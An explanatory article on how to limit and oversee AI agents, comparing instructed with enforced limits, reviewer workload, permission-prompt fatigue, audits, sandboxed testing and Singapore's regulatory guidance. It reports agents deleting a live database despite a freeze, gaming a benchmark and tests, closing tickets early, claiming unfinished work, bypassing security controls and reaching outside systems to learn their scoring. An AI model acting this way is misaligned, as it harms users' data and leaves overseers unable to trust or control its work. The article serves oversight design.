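Unlike Doctronic's AI in Utah, which can only renew prescriptions, a software agent can take hundreds of kinds of action. Its user often decides how much of its work to check, whereas a contract fixes how much of the Doctronic AI's work physicians must check. A coding agent typically reads a company's code, drafts a change, proposes it to the user and then carries it out by saving files or running commands. An office agent does the same with e-mails, spreadsheets or customer records. Before some of these steps, the software shows a permission prompt, which the user can accept or refuse.

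People increasingly hand over whole tasks to AI agents. According to an Anthropic analysis cited in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), users delegated a task to the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August.

### Limits in words and limits in the system

A user can limit an agent either by telling it what not to do or by configuring the systems it connects to so that they block those actions.

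| Limit | As an instruction | Enforced by the connected system |
|---|---|---|
| Leave live data alone | "Do not change the database" | The agent's database account can only read |
| Get new code reviewed | "Ask before you publish" | The code store rejects changes that no person has approved |
| Don't write to customers | "Only prepare drafts" | The mail connection can save messages but not send them |
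| Keep spending low | "Stay under $50" | The payment account declines anything above $50 in total |

An instruction works only if the model follows it every time, including late in a long task when it has hundreds of other details to handle. An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action even if the model fails to follow the instruction.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's agent, which builds and runs software for users, had deleted his live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

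Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in public posts that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also pointed out that users could restore a project from backups. With the separation and the planning mode, the system enforces the limit instead of relying on instructions in the conversation, whereas a backup makes a mistake easier to reverse.

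Backups help only if the agent can't damage them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. The possible damage depended on what the agent was able to do, and a warning in its prompt did not restrict that. Jarmak applies the same distinction to human review, which limits the agent only if a rejection blocks the action rather than just being recorded.

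Enforced limits are cruder than instructions. A read-only account prevents an accidental deletion, but it also prevents a legitimate repair, which someone then has to do by hand. Users who run into such refusals all day have a reason to give the agent broader access than it needs. But a general cap can cover situations nobody thought to write a rule for. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an owner who doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. A low spending cap would have stopped that refund.

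### Passing the tests without doing the task

In coding work, the goal is software that does what its users need, and the usual proxy objective is a set of automatic tests. An agent can try many versions of a program to find one that passes.

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was given the task of speeding up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name (the key) and returns it on request. The agent's version handled six times as much traffic and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program recalculated each one when it was requested. For example, if a benchmark always saves the text "item 17" under key 17 and "item 18" under key 18, a program can work out the right text from the key alone. The agent's version would fail on the first request for a customer's real data.

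The researchers identify two faults in the set-up. They admit they hadn't thought to write down the requirement that the store keep whatever values its users supply. The test data was also predictable, unlike real data. Random test values would have defeated this trick, but they would not have revealed other missing requirements, such as keeping the data after a crash. A mathematical proof that the program met the written requirements would not have covered the missing ones either.

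Mittal and colleagues collected user reports that include smaller versions of the same failure. One user's company measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customer-support tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Each is a single, unverified account, but both describe an agent improving the number it was given.

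Submitting the work is an even weaker proxy than passing the tests. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

Enforced limits can prevent some of these failures. If the agent can't edit the test files, it can't mark tests to be skipped, and if only a customer can close a ticket, the agent can't close it early. The key-value store would have passed even with these limits, because the agent had left the tests alone. Catching that failure required a test with different data, or a person who read the code to see where it kept the values.

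A second AI agent could do some of that reading, and it costs less than a person. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete requirements. For example, a reviewing agent that sees only the written requirements and the test results may agree that the store is correct and very fast. A search company has the same problem when its successive tests all use the same measure.

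### What users notice

Mittal and colleagues studied what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model searched the posts for failures in how an agent had carried out a task, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 types.

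Two of the failure types concern escalation. In 276 reports, the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have proceeded. Another 498 reports described agents doing work outside the task, and 88 described them bypassing a security control. These counts are not a reliable measure of how much more often agents ask too little than too much. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question, and the number of posts about each failure had no relation to how many respondents to the researchers' follow-up survey had experienced it.

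In that survey, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Each type of failure had only 14 to 17 raters. Of 17 raters, 15 had seen an agent give in to a user against the evidence, but only four had seen one appear to succeed without achieving the purpose of the task, and five had seen one bypass a security control. The failures with low figures may not be rare, because users can see flattery and excessive agreement in the conversation, whereas a bypassed control may leave no trace there. Participants also rated the more serious types of failure as harder to notice, which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on the user's attention.

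Users also recall failures poorly. Before the researchers showed any scenarios, they asked participants to describe a failure they had experienced, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Those accounts covered 14 of the 23 types, but after seeing the scenarios, participants collectively reported having experienced all 23. If a company asks its staff whether its agents have failed, their answers will therefore leave out many failures.

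### What an approved prompt tells you

Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code accept the great majority of its permission prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Radiologists in the mammography experiments often accepted wrong suggestions, and a permission prompt is easier to accept because one click lets the work continue.

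You can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether people are reading the requests they approve. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 199, or 99.5%, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. A company would have trouble telling these two people apart by their acceptance rates, even though only the first catches the harmful requests.

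A company can test whether its reviewers catch bad requests by planting some that a careful person would refuse but that are harmless if approved. If a reviewer refuses all 30 planted requests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate at about 10%. If they approve 15, the permission prompt provides much less protection than the company thinks. The planted requests need to resemble real mistakes, because someone who would refuse a command to delete everything might still approve a routine-looking change to the wrong customer's record.

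Prompts also interrupt the work. One Reddit user, paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues, supervises most of the agent's actions because it so often departs from the request, and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. Such a user will probably either stop using the agent or stop checking it.

### Reviewing the work of fifty agents

A company with many agents can employ people to review their approval requests. Suppose it has 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, and they send 10% of those 1,000 actions for approval. If each review takes two minutes, the 100 requests take 200 minutes every hour, so the company needs the equivalent of 3.3 people working without breaks.

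Three reviewers can answer only 90 requests an hour, so the queue would grow by ten an hour, and after an eight-hour day a new request would wait nearly an hour. Four reviewers could keep up, but if requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of two minutes before anyone opens a request. A fifth reviewer would cut the wait to about 25 seconds. These estimates assume that the agents get stuck independently. If they all depend on one system and it fails, their requests will arrive together, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut.

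Two minutes may also be too short. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that when an agent does a customer-service task in banking, human oversight often makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, make up another 20% to 25%. In customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. It names no bank and doesn't explain how it got the figures, so they are best read as a consultancy's general estimates. McKinsey also notes that token costs are much higher in tasks such as writing code.

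The article's figures give a rough estimate of the cost of one review. An agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and one that onboards 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so each additional customer adds about $2. If oversight accounts for the same share of that as in customer service, it costs about $1.45 per customer. If experts review 10% to 20% of runs, each review then costs about $7 to $15, which pays for 7 to 15 minutes at $60 an hour. With ten-minute reviews, the company with 50 agents would need nearly 17 reviewers.

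These costs give companies an incentive to cut oversight. By McKinsey's percentages, halving the amount of oversight would cut variable costs by 35% to 37.5%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by only 10% to 12.5%. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler. That is sensible if the agents make fewer mistakes as a result, but a company could save the same amount by setting the escalation threshold to tolerate more errors, and its accounts would look just as good.

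Enforced limits are a safer way to save reviewers' time. If agents do most of their work on copies, and nothing goes live until a person approves it, many actions no longer need a prompt. If this cut the share of actions needing approval from 10% to 2%, the same 200 minutes an hour would allow ten minutes for each of the 20 remaining requests. Reviewers could then read the code instead of just the agent's description of it. This matters because agents sometimes report work they haven't done, and Mittal and colleagues found 679 reports of this.

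### Reviewing everything or a selection

Requiring approval for every action after an agent has done something harmful may not catch more mistakes, because a fixed number of reviewers can give less attention to each action. In the example, 200 minutes of review spread over all 1,000 actions is 12 seconds each.

Suppose ten of those 1,000 actions are harmful and a two-minute review catches 80% of the harmful actions it covers. The comparison then depends on how many of the ten are among the 100 actions the escalation rule selects.

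| Harmful actions among the 100 selected | Caught by two-minute reviews | Catch rate at which a 12-second look at everything does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 24% |
| 1 (no better than chance) | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the rule finds six of the ten harmful actions, a 12-second look at every action would have to catch nearly half of them to match it. That is possible for a command that obviously deletes a database, but unlikely for the key-value store. If the rule is no better than chance, a quick look at everything needs to catch only 8% to match it, and blanket review may well be better, so selective review is worthwhile only if someone has checked that the rule selects well.

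The last row is a real possibility if the agent itself decides when to ask. Language models differ widely in how readily they escalate, and an agent that has found a way to pass all its tests has no apparent reason to be unsure. A stakes trigger is more dependable. For example, the company can have a person review every deletion, payment and customer message.

Random audits protect against a bad rule. If reviewers use 20 of their 100 two-minute reviews on actions drawn at random from those the rule let through, they will catch a harmful one about every six hours, even if the rule misses all ten harmful actions each hour. That is few, but enough for reviewers to learn within a day or so that the rule is failing.

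Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems or change what an agent does, and where they only add delay. He accepts that a bank may need to keep some checkpoints for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. MongoDB sells software to businesses that build agents, so it benefits if they deploy more of them. The argument is still sound, as long as a bank doesn't remove a checkpoint solely because its intervention rate is low.

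Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority one step at a time within a single type of action, without treating success in one type as evidence about another. Writing 500 good drafts is little evidence that an agent should be allowed to send them, and no evidence that it should be allowed to issue refunds.

### Tests that need limits of their own

A company has to test agents with working tools and long tasks, because an agent that can only describe what it would do may behave differently when it can act. This weakens the assumption that early tests affect nobody, since an agent that can run commands and reach other computers could affect people outside the test unless something prevents it.

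In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached an outside company's systems, apparently to learn how they were being scored. Krentsel and colleagues cite the incident as an attempt to cheat an evaluation. OpenAI afterwards paused for two weeks the training aimed at deploying its latest models, Axios reported in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI lost time on its most important work because of a failure in a test, before any customer was involved.

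Access limits are especially important in tests designed to find rare behaviour. A tester who runs enough trials for a 95% chance of seeing an agent try to leave its permitted area should expect about three attempts. Each attempt is a useful finding if the limits hold, but if they fail, the test causes the harm it was meant to predict, with little time to stop it when thousands of agents are running at once.

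If strict isolation keeps an agent from reaching anything realistic, testers can't see what it would do with real access. They can reduce this problem by giving the agent copies of outside services, with invented data and passwords that work nowhere else. They can also begin with a few agents, cap how long each one runs, and put the switch that stops them all outside the environment the agents control. The copies will never match the real world completely, so some failures will appear only after release, and the company needs limits on the live system as well.

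### What Singapore asks of financial firms

Limits on agents matter particularly to banks, because an agent with payment rights can lose money faster than anyone can read a permission prompt. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has addressed this problem in two documents that differ in status.

The first, which MAS published with financial and technology companies in July 2026, proposes a framework for agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), its premise is that agents work too fast for humans to intervene in practice, so a firm needs safeguards that act in real time. The framework covers what an agent may do, how the firm assesses a proposed action before the agent executes it, and what records the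 firm keeps for later review. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* adds that the framework defines how human oversight is activated, and gives the example of payment agents that carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates.

A bank might let an agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 and require an employee to review anything larger. The bank would also need to limit the total, because 1,000 payments of $9,900 would each pass the check and together move $9.9 million. Knight Capital's losses built up in the same way, through millions of orders whose combined total the firm did not check against a firm-wide limit.

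Like the US Market Access Rule, SAFR checks an action before it takes effect, but adopting SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that the SAFR paper is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued final guidelines on AI risk, which apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that firms should apply controls in proportion to the risk, including testing, human oversight and monitoring, and review them regularly. A firm remains accountable for AI that it buys from others. If it can't reduce the risk of an outside service to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or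 replacing the service.

A firm judges the risk by how much autonomy it has given the system and what would happen if the system performed badly. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), decisions on credit and insurance call for stricter controls, while basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading e-mails. Each firm decides how to meet the guidelines' expectations, so two banks could set quite different escalation thresholds for the same task.

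Singapore's more specific advice on escalation comes from a different body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and covers every industry. Its framework for agents, published in January 2026, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, because automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. These audits could use planted requests.

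Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, took a similar position that October, when members of parliament asked about agents after one of OpenAI's got into an Australian healthcare database. In The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026), she says that limits should depend on how sensitive the data are, how much autonomy the agent has, how severe the harm could be and how easily it could be remedied. She wants organisations to limit agents deliberately as well as tell them what to do.

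The financial guidelines' expectations on governance, inventories of AI tools and risk assessments apply from October 2027, and firms have until October 2028 to meet those on testing, monitoring and human control. MAS plans to consult the industry during 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents, so banks that deploy agents before then will have to set most of the limits themselves.
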